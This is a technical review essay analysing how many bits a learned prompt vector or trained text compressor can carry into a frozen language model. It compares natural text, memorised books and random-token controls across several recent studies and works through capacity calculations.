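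A larger model can reproduce the book without a vector. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B the first 500 tokens of *Alice* and let it continue from its own output, thirty tokens at a time. It produced a close copy of the entire book. When they tested two books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, added after the model's training data ended, the output bore little resemblance to the original. A vector trained to make this model recite *Alice* would therefore need to supply little more than the opening.

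LLaMA-1 7B is ten times smaller and certainly recalls less, so we can't assume the same was true of the ReFT test. How much recall would it take to explain the result?

### The 1,916-bit calculation

The random tokens give a starting point, because neither prediction nor recall can help with them. LLaMA-1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If each token is a uniform draw, it takes log₂ 32,000, or about 14.97 bits, to specify, and 128 of them take

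128 × 14.97 ≈ 1,916 bits.

Wu and colleagues give the figure as "over 128 bits", apparently counting one bit per token. This is true, but the actual amount is about fifteen times larger. All of this information has to come from the learned numbers, because the frozen model and the prompt are the same whichever random tokens the researchers draw.

Now suppose that 1,916 bits is also the most that the vector can carry when the target is the book. Spread over 2,048 tokens, that is

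1,916 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.94 bits per token.

The rest would have to come from the model. So without the vector, the passage's average surprisal could be at most about 0.94 bits per token.

That is far too low for ordinary prose, on which the large GPT-2 averages about 4 bits per token. LLaMA-1 is a better predictor, but Cooper and colleagues provide strong evidence that this doesn't explain the gap. They ran a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after its training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of the roughly 62,000 overlapping 50-token passages they tested had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to about 1 bit per token. The conversion is approximate because they let the model choose only among its 40 likeliest tokens at each step. On the assumption above, LLaMA-1 7B would have had to predict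 2,048 tokens of *Alice* in a row more easily, on average, than Llama 3.1 70B could predict the easiest passage in a new novel.

Knowledge of English alone can't explain this result. Either the model recalled much of the book, or the vector can store more than the limit of 128 random tokens suggests.

Recall would have to be extensive. Cooper and colleagues use an extraction threshold equivalent to 0.2 bits per token. Llama 2 7B, the nearest model in their results to LLaMA-1 7B, meets it for only 6.44% of *Alice*. Even if those passages required zero bits, the other 94% would still have to average about 1 bit per token.

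This is possible, because text can be partly memorised, with a surprisal well below that of new prose but above the extraction threshold. Cooper and colleagues also found that longer prefixes bring out more memorised text, and by the end of the ReFT passage the model had some 2,000 tokens of the book as context instead of 50. The opening of *Alice* may also be better known than its later chapters. Still, a 7B model would need to have partly memorised nearly all of the passage.

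There are also good reasons to doubt the 1,916-bit limit. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings with "an educated guess without tuning", and warn that they may have heavily underestimated what the models can do. They used the same settings for every target, and 1,000 epochs may have been too few for random ones, as 500 steps may have been in the GPT-2 study. The falling learning rate adds to this concern because it makes the steps smaller late in training, when a slow run still has progress to make.

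The metric is also harsh, since a vector that gets 127 of 128 random tokens right scores zero if the wrong one comes first. Random targets may therefore have been harder to optimise for, regardless of how much a vector can hold.

### A codebook of 256 random pairs

A second experiment in the same appendix also provides evidence on this point, although Wu and colleagues designed it to test how many separate items one edit could hold. They wrote prompts such as "RAND#ID1->", each with a different ID number, and assigned each one a random token as its answer. They then trained a single edit, with the same settings as before, to make the model answer every prompt correctly. This worked reliably for up to 256 pairs, with near-perfect recall when the edit was at layer 20 of the 13B model.

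The edit no longer adds the same vector every time. The direction r and the value b are the same for all 256 prompts, but each prompt produces a different hidden state h, so the amount b − r·h varies. (The paper calls b "input-dependent", which can't be right for one learned number.) After the edit, all the hidden states have the same value along r. They still differ in other directions because of how the frozen model processed the ID numbers. Gradient descent has to find an r and b that make the later layers turn each state into the right token.

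This control removes even more than a sequence of random tokens does. Each answer is one token long, so the target has no word order and no preceding words from which the model could guess the next. The answers are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining. Unlike in a sequence, a mistake on one pair doesn't affect the others.

If the answers are uniform draws from the whole vocabulary, 256 of them amount to

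256 × 14.97 ≈ 3,831 bits,

which is twice as much as the 128 random tokens. Near-perfect recall means a little less than that in practice. The frozen model's response to the ID numbers is the same for every possible codebook, so the learned numbers have to carry the information about which codebook it is. An edit of this kind, with the same untuned settings, can therefore carry much more than 1,916 bits, at least in the 13B model. The limit on random sequences probably comes from the difficulty of finding a vector that produces a long chain without an error, or of reading one out by self-attention. The nearly 800 random tokens that Kuratov and colleagues recovered from one vector also suggest that 128 was not a fundamental limit.

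With 3,831 bits available, recovering 2,048 tokens of *Alice* would require a surprisal of about 1.9 bits per token. That is low for a 13B model from 2023, but plausible for a children's classic that the model has partly memorised. There is also no reason to treat 3,831 bits as the maximum.

Most likely, then, the vector carried at least some of the book, the model predicted a lot of it from ordinary knowledge of English, and recall from pretraining made the passage easier to encode than new prose would have been. We can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Kuratov and colleagues later removed recall from the comparison by using fan fiction published after the models' training.

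Measuring the remaining contribution, from what the model has learned about language, requires a different comparison. Wu and colleagues mention earlier experiments that found directions in hidden states that controlled the output even in networks with random, untrained weights. They did not run the *Alice* test on such a network, which would have shown how much text a vector can make the architecture produce without any training.

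## Counting bits: natural text and random words stored in one vector

In the ReFT test, the models had probably memorised parts of *Alice*, and counting tokens did not measure how many bits the vector supplied. Kuratov and colleagues addressed both problems by including natural text too recent for their models to have seen and by measuring bits as well as tokens. With one learned prompt vector, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 1,568 tokens of books but only 792 tokens of random words. Yet the vector supplied a similar number of bits, 4,866 for books and 4,541 for random words.

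### How much one vector could hold

Kuratov and colleagues trained one prompt vector per text for up to 5,000 steps, stopping early if the model predicted every token correctly. They tested 14 models and used 50 natural-text passages at each length.

We can work out a ceiling before training anything. A vector of d numbers, stored at b bits each, takes up d × b bits. A token from a vocabulary of size |V| carries at most log₂|V| bits. The number of tokens L that the vector can specify is therefore at most

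$$L\le\frac{d\,b}{\log_2|V|}$$

Each input vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so specifying one token takes up to 16.97 bits. At 16.97 bits each, one vector can hold at most about 3,860 tokens.

This ceiling applies to arbitrary sequences, in which any token can follow any other, but not to books. If a model can encode a novel in only 3 bits per token, 65,536 bits could in principle specify a passage of more than 21,000 tokens.

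Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a more general version. They assume that a model cannot distinguish numbers closer together than some ε, and that its vectors stay within a distance r of zero. With m learned vectors as input, the model can then produce at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

different outputs. If each number has 2ᵇ distinguishable values, this comes to 2^(dbm) outputs. There are |V|^L sequences of length L, so once L exceeds m × d × b / log₂|V|, some of them are out of reach. For one vector, this is the formula above. The limit grows in proportion to m, and Kuratov and colleagues did find nearly linear growth in practice. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B recovered 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one.

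### Tokens recovered, tokens gained, bits gained

The headline figure of 1,568 is what Kuratov and colleagues call decoding capacity, the greatest length at which accuracy stays above 99%:

$$L_{\max}=\max\{L:\mathrm{Acc}(L)>0.99\}$$

They measure accuracy under teacher forcing. The threshold allows 15 errors in a text of 1,568 tokens but none in a text of 100 or fewer, so it is harsher on short texts. (Even the few errors it allows can ruin greedy decoding, as Tarasov and colleagues found.)

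Decoding capacity gives the vector credit for tokens that the model would have predicted anyway. The other two measures subtract the model's unaided performance. Token gain is the number of correct tokens with the vector minus the number without it:

$$C_{\text{tokens}}=C_{\text{tokens}}^{\text{LM}+z}-C_{\text{tokens}}^{\text{LM}}$$

If the model gets four tokens out of ten right by itself and all ten with the vector, the token gain is six. But this treats all six alike. One may have been the model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3, while another had a probability of one in a million. The first needs a nudge of 1.7 bits and the second needs 20. Information gain takes account of this by subtracting total surprisals:

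$$C_H=H_{\text{LM}}-H_{\text{LM}+z}$$

H is the surprisal of the whole text in bits, first without the vector and then with it.

### Books, fan fiction and random words

The books came from PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg texts. PG-19 is part of Pythia's training data, and the other models had very likely seen these texts in training too.

To rule out recall, Kuratov and colleagues downloaded 21 works of fan fiction, each over 20,000 words and posted after October 2024. The models will have known about Harry Potter and Star Wars, which helps them predict a character's name, but they can't have memorised the passages.

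For the random-word control, the group drew words from the 100,000 most common in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. The table shows six of the 14 models. OLMo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Mamba has a different architecture, which carries forward a fixed-size state as an LSTM does.

| Model | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random words |
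|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| OLMo 1B | 384 | 249 | 1,901 | 1,852 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The models recovered about as many tokens from fan fiction as from books. Llama 3.1 8B again recovered 1,568 tokens, with a gain of 4,769 bits. Pythia 1.4B recovered 192 tokens from fan fiction, slightly more than the 160 it recovered from books in its own training data. Recall from pretraining therefore adds little for a typical book, which agrees with what Cooper and colleagues found for most books.

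The 792 random tokens seem to be a better result than is typical. The average token gain on random words was 623, and the model can guess few of these tokens without the vector, so it could probably reproduce a typical list in full only up to about 620 tokens.

The paper reports that a vector supplies the same number of bits whatever the text, with Pythia as the exception. But in its appendix, nine of the 14 models gained between 26% and 50% more bits on random words than on books. These were all four Pythia models, all four Mamba models and OPT 1.3B, an older model from Meta. The gap was within 7% only for the Llama models, OLMo and a cut-down Llama called Sheared-LLaMA. The smallest Mamba also recovered more tokens of random words than of books, 84 against 32, which is the reverse of what the earlier LSTM and GPT-2 studies found.

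### A budget of bits

For each model, Kuratov and colleagues plotted the surprisal of every text before and after adding its vector. The points follow a simple pattern. If the text starts below some number of bits C, which depends on the model, the vector brings its surprisal down to almost nothing and the model recovers it. If the text starts above C, the vector takes off about C bits and the rest remains:

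$$H_{\text{after}}\approx\max(0,\;H_{\text{before}}-C)$$

The vector has a fixed budget, in other words, and the model recovers a text if the budget covers its surprisal. Suppose a text costs h bits per token on average, so that L tokens cost h × L. The longest recoverable text then has a length of about

$$L^*\approx\frac{C}{h}$$

To see what this predicts for Llama 3.1 8B, we need h for each kind of text. When Tarasov and colleagues repeated the experiment on books and insisted on perfect accuracy, they recovered 1,438 tokens on average with a gain of 4,391 bits, or 3.05 bits per token. For random words, dividing the information gain by the token gain gives 4,541 / 623, or about 7.3 bits per token. Now give the vector the same budget of 4,500 bits in both cases:

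books: 4,500 / 3.05 ≈ 1,475 tokens

random words: 4,500 / 7.3 ≈ 616 tokens

So the model should recover 2.4 times as many tokens of book text as of random words, even though the two vectors store the same amount of information. The reported ratio, 1,568 to 792, is 2.0. A large gap in tokens is therefore not evidence that the vector for the random text stores less information.

A separate measurement gives a similar ratio. Kuratov and colleagues compressed their texts with arithmetic coding, which uses a model's probabilities to compress text. With Pythia 160M, they shrank books by a factor of 6.8 and random words by a factor of 2.8, so random words took 2.4 times as many bits for the same amount of text. The exact match is partly luck, because this comparison is based on a different model and on characters instead of tokens.

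Random words compress at all because the model can often predict the end of a word from its beginning, as with the scrambled *Alice*. Kuratov and colleagues warn that sampling dictionary words, which can split into several tokens, may therefore "slightly overestimate" capacity compared with sampling tokens.

"Slightly" is an understatement for the token count. Tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary require at least 17 bits each, so 4,541 bits would be enough for fewer than 270 of them, about a third of the reported 792. The information gain needs no such correction, because it already counts few bits for the end of a word, which is easy to predict.

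Tarasov and colleagues found evidence for the budget at the level of single tokens. Their method adds one token of the target at a time and retrains the vector until the model gets the whole passage right, so they could count the training steps each new token took. More surprising tokens tended to take more steps. The rank correlation between a token's surprisal and its number of steps was between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models, and it was positive for all 50 passages in each. The correlation did not weaken when they controlled for the token's position, so it isn't just a result of later tokens being harder to add.

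The budget is only approximately fixed, though. In another experiment, Tarasov and colleagues changed the temperature of the loss, a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. At a low temperature, a token that scores slightly higher than its rivals gets a probability close to 1, so training stops raising its score. Pythia 1.4B recovered 670 tokens with a gain of 1,346 bits at a temperature of 0.25, and 505 tokens with a gain of 1,771 bits at 0.75.

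More tokens were recovered from fewer bits because a prediction can be correct without being confident. A token with a probability of 0.4 counts as recovered if every other token is less probable, although 1.3 bits of its surprisal remain. The formula C / h is a rule of thumb because it assumes that the vector removes all of the surprisal.

### Two conclusions that fit together

Kuratov and colleagues conclude from these results that the vector's capacity is "language agnostic" and that a model's ability to compress text this way does not depend on knowledge of natural language gained in pretraining. This seems to contradict Subramani and colleagues, who concluded from their controls that the language model was helping.

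The two findings are compatible, because one group compared lengths and the other compared bits. Take the 1,475 tokens of a book that a budget of 4,500 bits would cover. Someone with no model, who treated every token in the vocabulary as equally likely, would need about 25,000 bits to specify them. Llama's predictions save about 20,500 of those, and the vector supplies the remaining 4,500. The same sum for other targets gives:

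| Target | Tokens | Bits with no model | Saved by the model's predictions | Supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 1,475 | 25,000 | 20,500 | 4,500 |
| Random words | 616 | 10,450 | 5,950 | 4,500 |
| Uniformly random tokens | 265 | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |

The model's knowledge of language matters a great deal in the second column, as Subramani and colleagues saw, but makes no difference in the last column, as Kuratov and colleagues saw. The claim that compression does not depend on knowledge of language is correct for bits, at least with the Llama models, but not for tokens.

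The 4,500 bits in the vector for a book correct one model's predictions, and a model that made different predictions would need different corrections. The vector is therefore not a self-contained copy of part of the text.

### Does the budget depend on training?

Another result from Kuratov and colleagues does not fit well with the description "language agnostic". They divided each model's token gain by its theoretical maximum and called the ratio capacity utilisation. Llama 3.2 1B reached 22% on books, while Pythia 1.4B, whose vectors have the same number of dimensions, reached less than 8%. In general, newer models did better than older ones of similar size. They infer that pretraining quality affects how well a model can use its input vectors, and they suggest utilisation as a sign of how well trained a model is.

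If so, the budget must depend on what the model learned. The two claims can be reconciled if the budget is the same for English and for random words but depends on a skill that the model acquired by training on language, such as reading different details from one input vector at different points in a text.

However, the evidence for a difference between models is weaker than it appears. One comparison relies on an incorrect vector size. The paper lists Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as both having input vectors of 4,096 numbers, but those of Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072. The larger model gained more tokens even on random words, 623 against 457, and the researchers take this to mean that extra parameters help a model use the space. With the correct size, the smaller model's ceiling falls to about 2,900 tokens, and both models use 16% of their capacity on random words.

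The search for the vector also matters. Kuratov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. When Tarasov and colleagues tried other rates on books, the gain for Pythia 1.4B rose steeply:

| Learning rate | Bits gained, Pythia 1.4B | Bits gained, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 581 | 3,760 |
| 0.1 | 846 | 3,028 |
| 0.5 | 1,694 | 2,758 |
| 1.0 | 1,737 | 3,381 |

Llama shows no such trend. A learning rate of 0.01 happened to suit it but reduced Pythia's gain by a factor of three. With a better rate, Pythia 1.4B gained more than the 1,500 bits that Tarasov and colleagues report for Llama 3.2 1B at a rate of 0.1. Kuratov and colleagues caution against comparing bits between models with different vocabularies, so it means little that Pythia's figure is higher. Much of the apparent difference between old and new models may therefore come from the optimiser.

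This could also explain why Pythia gained more bits on random words than on books. The book figure of 793 bits was clearly far below what the model can do. The random-word figure of 1,108 bits may also have been too low, but by a smaller margin. None of these studies reran the random words at higher learning rates.

Alternatively, some of the information gain on random words may not come from storing the words. The gain is measured from the surprisal without the vector, which is higher because a model trained on prose gives a lot of probability to grammatical continuations that never come. A vector could lower that surprisal just by signalling that the text is a list of unrelated words, which is true of every random list. Training a single vector on many lists and testing it on new ones would measure this effect.

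An experiment by Tarasov and colleagues gives better evidence that the budget depends on the model. They kept only the first few layers of a model, retrained it briefly to repair the damage, and again measured how much of a book it could recover from one vector. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32.

A one-layer model also predicts text badly, so each token needs more bits. That must explain some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. Even a model that guessed uniformly would need only 17 bits per token, 5.6 times the full model's 3.05, while the recovered length changed by a factor of 15. The bit budget must therefore have more than doubled between one layer and 32. This doesn't show whether the extra layers helped because of what they had learned or because there were more of them.

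No model comes close to filling the vector. The 4,866 bits that Llama 3.1 8B gained on books are 7.4% of the 65,536 available. Utilisation measured in tokens is 28%, but that measure counts every token gained as a full 17 bits. The gain is 1.2 bits per number in the vector. Morris and colleagues, who also used random sequences to measure storage, found that the trained weights of a language model hold about 3.5 to 3.8 bits each.

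The vector uses about 13 bits of space for every bit it supplies. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) altered hidden activations to force chosen outputs and found a similar ratio of 16 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output.

Some of the unused space is taken up by duplicates, which are different vectors that produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token text from different starting points and found that they were barely more similar to each other than to the vectors of other texts. Tarasov and colleagues likewise found that equally good vectors for one passage were further from each other than from their common starting point. If a huge number of vectors produce the same text, the vectors can produce far fewer different texts than there are vectors.

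### Two vectors and a single pass

In all of these experiments, the model can use what it learned about English because it receives the preceding words at every step. Mezentsev and Oseledets removed those words and had the model produce the whole text at once.

To generate N tokens, the model receives N input vectors, one called e followed by N − 1 copies of another called m. The model runs once, and its prediction at each position should match the corresponding token of the target. Gradient descent trains e and m, and the model never receives any of the target text as input.

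One vector is not enough for this, because if every position receives the same vector, every position computes the same result and the model has to predict the same token N times. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, and the Llama models use position only to set the weights, which make no difference when the values being averaged are identical. In a test on Llama 3.2 1B, a single repeated vector gave an accuracy of 45% on texts of two tokens, 17% on four and 1% on 256, roughly as expected if the model can get only one token right. Putting a different vector first allows the results to differ between positions, because positions can then give different weights to e.

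Mezentsev and Oseledets used the same kinds of text as Kuratov and colleagues, including random words from GloVe. For each text, they trained either both vectors or only e, with m shared among all texts. The table gives the greatest length recovered with at least 99% accuracy.

| Model | Books, both vectors trained | Random words, both trained | Books, m shared | Random words, m shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
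| Llama 3.2 1B | 362 | 256 | 181 | 181 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 512 | 362 | 256 | 256 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 724 | 512 | 362 | 256 |

The advantage of natural text shrinks here, and in two of the models it disappears when the texts share m. Any gap is always a single step on the grid of lengths, where each length is about 1.4 times the previous one, so the true ratio could be anything from just over 1 to almost 2.

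A fixed capacity in bits no longer describes the results. With both vectors trained, the longest random texts that Llama 3.2 1B recovered had 56% more total surprisal than the longest passages from books. This makes sense, because surprisal measures how hard a token is to predict from the words before it, and the model no longer has those words. If it had no other way to use its knowledge, every token would take up about the same capacity, and the longest passages recovered from books would be about as long as the longest random texts.

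The remaining advantage may come from word frequency, since the model can favour common words without any context. It may also come from attention to earlier positions, whose hidden states may already contain the model's guesses at the earlier words.

Mezentsev and Oseledets also compared generating text in a single pass with ordinary step-by-step generation. They report that the capacity for random text was about the same in a single pass, and in some cases exactly the same, while the capacity for natural text typically halved and sometimes fell fivefold. This suggests that the model helps with natural text by using the preceding words.

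The contrast is less clear when their figures are compared with those of Kuratov and colleagues, with one trained vector per text in both. In the three Llama models, going to a single pass cut text from books to 23–35% of its former length, but it also cut random words to 32–57%. Natural text lost a larger share of its length than random words in every Llama model, though not in the two larger Pythia models.

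The paper interprets the gap between natural and random text in two ways. In the results section, it infers that the vectors do not store tokens directly and instead draw on the model's language modelling ability. In the conclusion, it says that the process "does not fully leverage" that ability and may rely mostly on low-level patterns of tokens. The second interpretation fits the results better, since natural text's advantage was at most one step on the grid.

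To support it, Mezentsev and Oseledets point out that the models did no better on text they had generated themselves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text was sampled at random from the model's probabilities, which produces many unlikely words. For Llama 3.2 1B, 362 tokens of its own text had a total surprisal only 7% below that of 362 tokens from books, so there was little reason to expect the model to recover a longer passage.

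The vectors seem to contain something besides a list of tokens. When Mezentsev and Oseledets had a model write several continuations of the same opening, the vectors for those continuations were closer together than the vectors for equally similar texts with different openings. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, trained such pairs of vectors for paraphrases and found that m grouped the paraphrases by meaning more clearly than e did. They did not test random text, and they stopped training at 90% accuracy, so many of their vectors would not have reproduced the text exactly.

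## Random text given to trained text compressors

Fitting a vector to each text by gradient descent is slow. Tarasov and colleagues point out that a compressor that produced the vectors in a single pass would remove this bottleneck. Researchers have built such compressors by training an encoder, a network that turns new text into vectors without further training. These encoders can do very well on ordinary prose and still fail almost completely on random text. Part of the reason may be the encoder, which the earlier experiments did not use.

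### An encoder, 128 memory slots and a frozen decoder

The standard example is the ICAE, which Ge, Hu and colleagues built from LLaMA in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2023). The encoder is a copy of LLaMA with small trainable matrices added using a method called LoRA, and these matrices are about 1% of the model's size.

To compress a text of up to 512 tokens, the software appends 128 "memory tokens" to it, runs the encoder, and keeps the output vectors at those 128 positions, which Ge and colleagues call memory slots. The decoder is the original LLaMA, still frozen. It receives the slots like a learned prompt of 128 vectors, followed by a special marker that triggers it to reproduce the text.

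Ge and colleagues trained the encoder on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They trained it so that the decoder could both reproduce each text and continue it. Training took 200,000 updates on batches of 256 texts. The trained encoder compressed eight new texts of 512 tokens each in 0.6 seconds.

Reproduction was nearly perfect for texts of up to 300 tokens. At around 500 tokens, the first error in the median text came about 60% of the way through.

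### Adding one to every token number

Ge and colleagues then compared three kinds of 512-token text, each compressed into 128 slots:

| Text | Loss | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| "Patterned" random | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 0.2 |

The patterned text is a control that the earlier studies did not use. The researchers made it by taking normal text and adding 1 to each token's vocabulary number. This replaces each token with the next one in the vocabulary, which is usually an unrelated word or word piece.

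The shifted text looks like gibberish, but it keeps the statistical pattern of the original. If "the" occurs thirty times in a passage, its replacement also occurs thirty times, in the same positions. Pairs of tokens that often occur together become other pairs that occur together just as often. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original English by subtracting 1 from every token number, so the shifted text contains no more information than the original.

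Shifting removes the text's meaning and nearly all the patterns LLaMA has learned about which tokens follow which. A shuffled control, by contrast, keeps the familiar words but destroys their order. The low score on shifted text shows that the ICAE needed regularities the models already knew, not just any regularity.

The gap between 1.63 and 4.55 does not by itself show that the encoder used the repetition. The loss is computed with teacher forcing, so the decoder could have picked up some of the repetition from the preceding tokens. Ge and colleagues do not report the loss without the slots, which would separate the two effects.

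### How much of the random text got through

BLEU overstates the failure. Suppose a decoder gets a quarter of the tokens right, scattered at random through the text. Then about 1/4 of single tokens, 1/16 of two-token runs, 1/64 of three-token runs and 1/256 of four-token runs are correct. The geometric mean of these shares gives a BLEU of only 3, close to the score for shifted text.

The loss gives a better idea of what the slots carried. If it is in natural-log units, as is usual, 4.55 corresponds to 6.6 bits per token. If "completely random" means uniform draws, which take 15 bits each with LLaMA's vocabulary, the slots supplied the difference:

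(15.0 − 6.6) × 512 ≈ 4,300 bits.

For normal text, Ge and colleagues report a perplexity of about 10 for LLaMA, or 3.3 bits per token. The slots therefore had to supply only

3.3 × 512 ≈ 1,700 bits,

and they supplied nearly all of it. On these assumptions, the encoder passed on about two and a half times as much information about the random text as about the normal text, and still scored 0.2. (The figure for random text would be lower if the researchers drew common tokens more often than rare ones.)

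### Encoder or decoder?

Random text needs more bits than ordinary text, but the ICAE's slots had ample room for them, with one slot of several thousand numbers for every four tokens. The ReFT test and the results of Kuratov and colleagues show that a frozen decoder can reproduce random text if it receives the right vectors. The most likely explanation for the ICAE's failure is that its encoder did not produce those vectors.

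The encoder may struggle with random text for two reasons. It learned to help LLaMA with the kinds of text in the Pile, where LLaMA can predict many tokens by itself, so training put little pressure on it to record every token exactly. It also has only one attempt at each text and gets no feedback on the result, whereas gradient descent can correct the vector repeatedly.

Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues (2026), in *GradMem*, isolated the second reason. They gave small four-layer models a list of random pairs, such as "k7" and "Qz", to store in eight vectors. Each model then had to give the second half of a pair when shown the first. One version wrote the vectors in a single pass and the other by gradient descent. Both had trained on random pairs, so unfamiliar material wasn't the problem for either.

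With eight pairs, the single-pass and gradient-descent versions were both almost perfect. With 96 pairs, the single-pass version answered 12.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.6% after one step of gradient descent and 88.4% after five. Letting the single-pass version reread the list did not reliably help. The researchers trained all the weights of these models for the task, including the part that reads the vectors, so the numbers don't apply to a frozen LLaMA. But the results show that a single-pass encoder can fall well short of gradient descent even on the kind of text it was trained for.

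It is also hard to train an encoder to imitate gradient descent. *CoRoVA* (2025), a project on code completion, describes an attempt to train a network to predict the single vectors that optimisation finds. The network succeeded only on a small set of examples that it had in effect memorised. The targets were erratic because one text can have many vectors that are far apart, and a small change to a vector often produced a completely different text. An encoder like the ICAE's has an easier task because it can use any vectors that the decoder can interpret correctly.

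The training text matters too. Commercial models' training data is mostly secret, so Lv, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution Matters*, pretrained encoders and decoders from scratch. They joined them as in the ICAE and trained only the encoder side. When both halves had been pretrained on web text, BLEU on new web text was 42.1. Replacing the encoder with one pretrained mostly on scientific papers, code and mathematics lowered it to 34.7. Making the same change to the decoder instead lowered it to 27.0.

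Lv and colleagues also measured the surprisal of each test text under the encoder and the decoder. Texts with higher encoder surprisal were reconstructed with more errors, but decoder surprisal showed no clear relationship with reconstruction quality. With optimised vectors, which have no encoder, whether a text can be recovered depends largely on its surprisal under the decoder. A random-text test of a trained compressor therefore tests the encoder and decoder together, and a low score does not show which one failed.

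In their most extreme case, Lv and colleagues reversed the usual control by giving ordinary text to a system whose decoder had been pretrained only on random characters. Every metric fell to nearly zero, and the decoder produced random characters. This is probably because the decoder had never learned to use information from earlier positions, since earlier characters in random text don't help predict the next one. If so, a decoder may need to train on text with some structure before it can read even arbitrary content out of a vector.

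### Does the model memorise selectively?

Ge and colleagues see their results as strong support for the idea that "an LLM's memorization pattern is highly similar to humans". Besides the random-text scores, they point to errors the ICAE made when restoring a research abstract. "Large pretrained language models" became "large pretrained models", and "The results prove" became "The experimental evidence proves". They compare these errors to those of a person who has understood a text and remembers it in their own words.

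Some of the errors look like that. But the same restoration also changes a statement that in-context learning "behaves similarly to explicit finetuning" to say that it "behaves like us to the same extent", which is fluent but meaningless. The decoder seems to have continued with plausible words where the slots did not specify the right ones.

The random-text scores add little to the comparison with people. People also remember sentences better than nonsense, but so would any system with limited capacity and good predictions about English, even if it didn't select what to remember.

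Other studies provide better evidence of selection. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) tested models that compress a long context into a few "gist tokens". The models were more likely to lose facts unrelated to the context's main subject than facts that fitted it.

*When Less is More* (2026) used passages with deliberately false statements, such as one that puts Einstein's birth in France. The researchers trained compressors of different sizes for the same frozen decoder and asked questions about the altered facts. At fourfold compression, a Llama compressor with 90 billion weights had a BLEU of 97, against 94 for one with a billion. However, the decoder gave the passage's answer only 71% of the time with the larger compressor, compared with 83% with the smaller one. Since the decoder was the same, the difference came from the vectors. The larger compressor's own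 knowledge had apparently replaced some of what was in the passage.

This is selective in a sense and fits Ge and colleagues' examples. It also means that a trained compressor has two sources of help with prediction, because the language patterns the encoder has learned can shape the vectors before the decoder applies its own.

### Random letters in an optical compressor

The most informative recent test uses DeepSeek-OCR, a compressor that works on images. It encodes a picture of a page as a small number of vectors, and a language model writes out the text from them. DeepSeek presented it as a way to fit long documents into fewer vectors than the text has tokens.

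Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, took the text of 112 English pages and damaged it in several ways before turning it back into images. In one version, they replaced key words with absurd ones, so that "butterfly" might become "breadflutter". In another, they shuffled the letters within 10% of the words. For the random control, they filled pages of matching length with invented words of two to ten random letters. The table shows precision for three modes, from the fewest vectors per page (Tiny) to the most (Base):

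| Text | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The absurd words hurt decoding much more when there were few vectors, which suggests that the decoder relies more on learned patterns of English when the image provides less information.

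Liang and colleagues also ran the random pages through PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that separates recognising characters from modelling language. Its precision fell by only 4.9 points, to 89.5%. The random pages were therefore legible, and DeepSeek-OCR's failure came from how it encoded or decoded them. Few text-only studies similarly check that their control text is recoverable.

The paper overstates its result when it concludes that the gap "conclusively proves" that most of the accuracy in compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". A random mixed-case letter takes log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits, to encode, while a good language model can encode a letter of ordinary English in roughly 1 bit. The vectors must therefore hold several times as much information for a random page as for an English page of the same length, so the 19.8% in Tiny mode doesn't measure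 how much of an English page the system recognises visually. Some of the wrong outputs also preserve much of the input, such as "piwZckus" for "pWxZCks".

*MinerU-Diffusion* (2026) started from the same 112 pages but shuffled whole words, which leaves every word familiar and easy to read. Systems that write text one token at a time still became sharply worse as more words moved. A diffusion decoder, which doesn't have to write from left to right, followed the image more closely. This suggests that the decoder is one source of the problem, though the systems also differed in other ways.

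Text-only compressors have improved a great deal since the ICAE. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) adapted a model with half a billion weights, which then reproduced 97.4% of news articles of up to 1,024 tokens word for word. They also tested a later release of the ICAE on three collections of prose. For texts of up to 512 tokens, its BLEU score ranged from 71 to 86, so recovery varied considerably even among natural texts.

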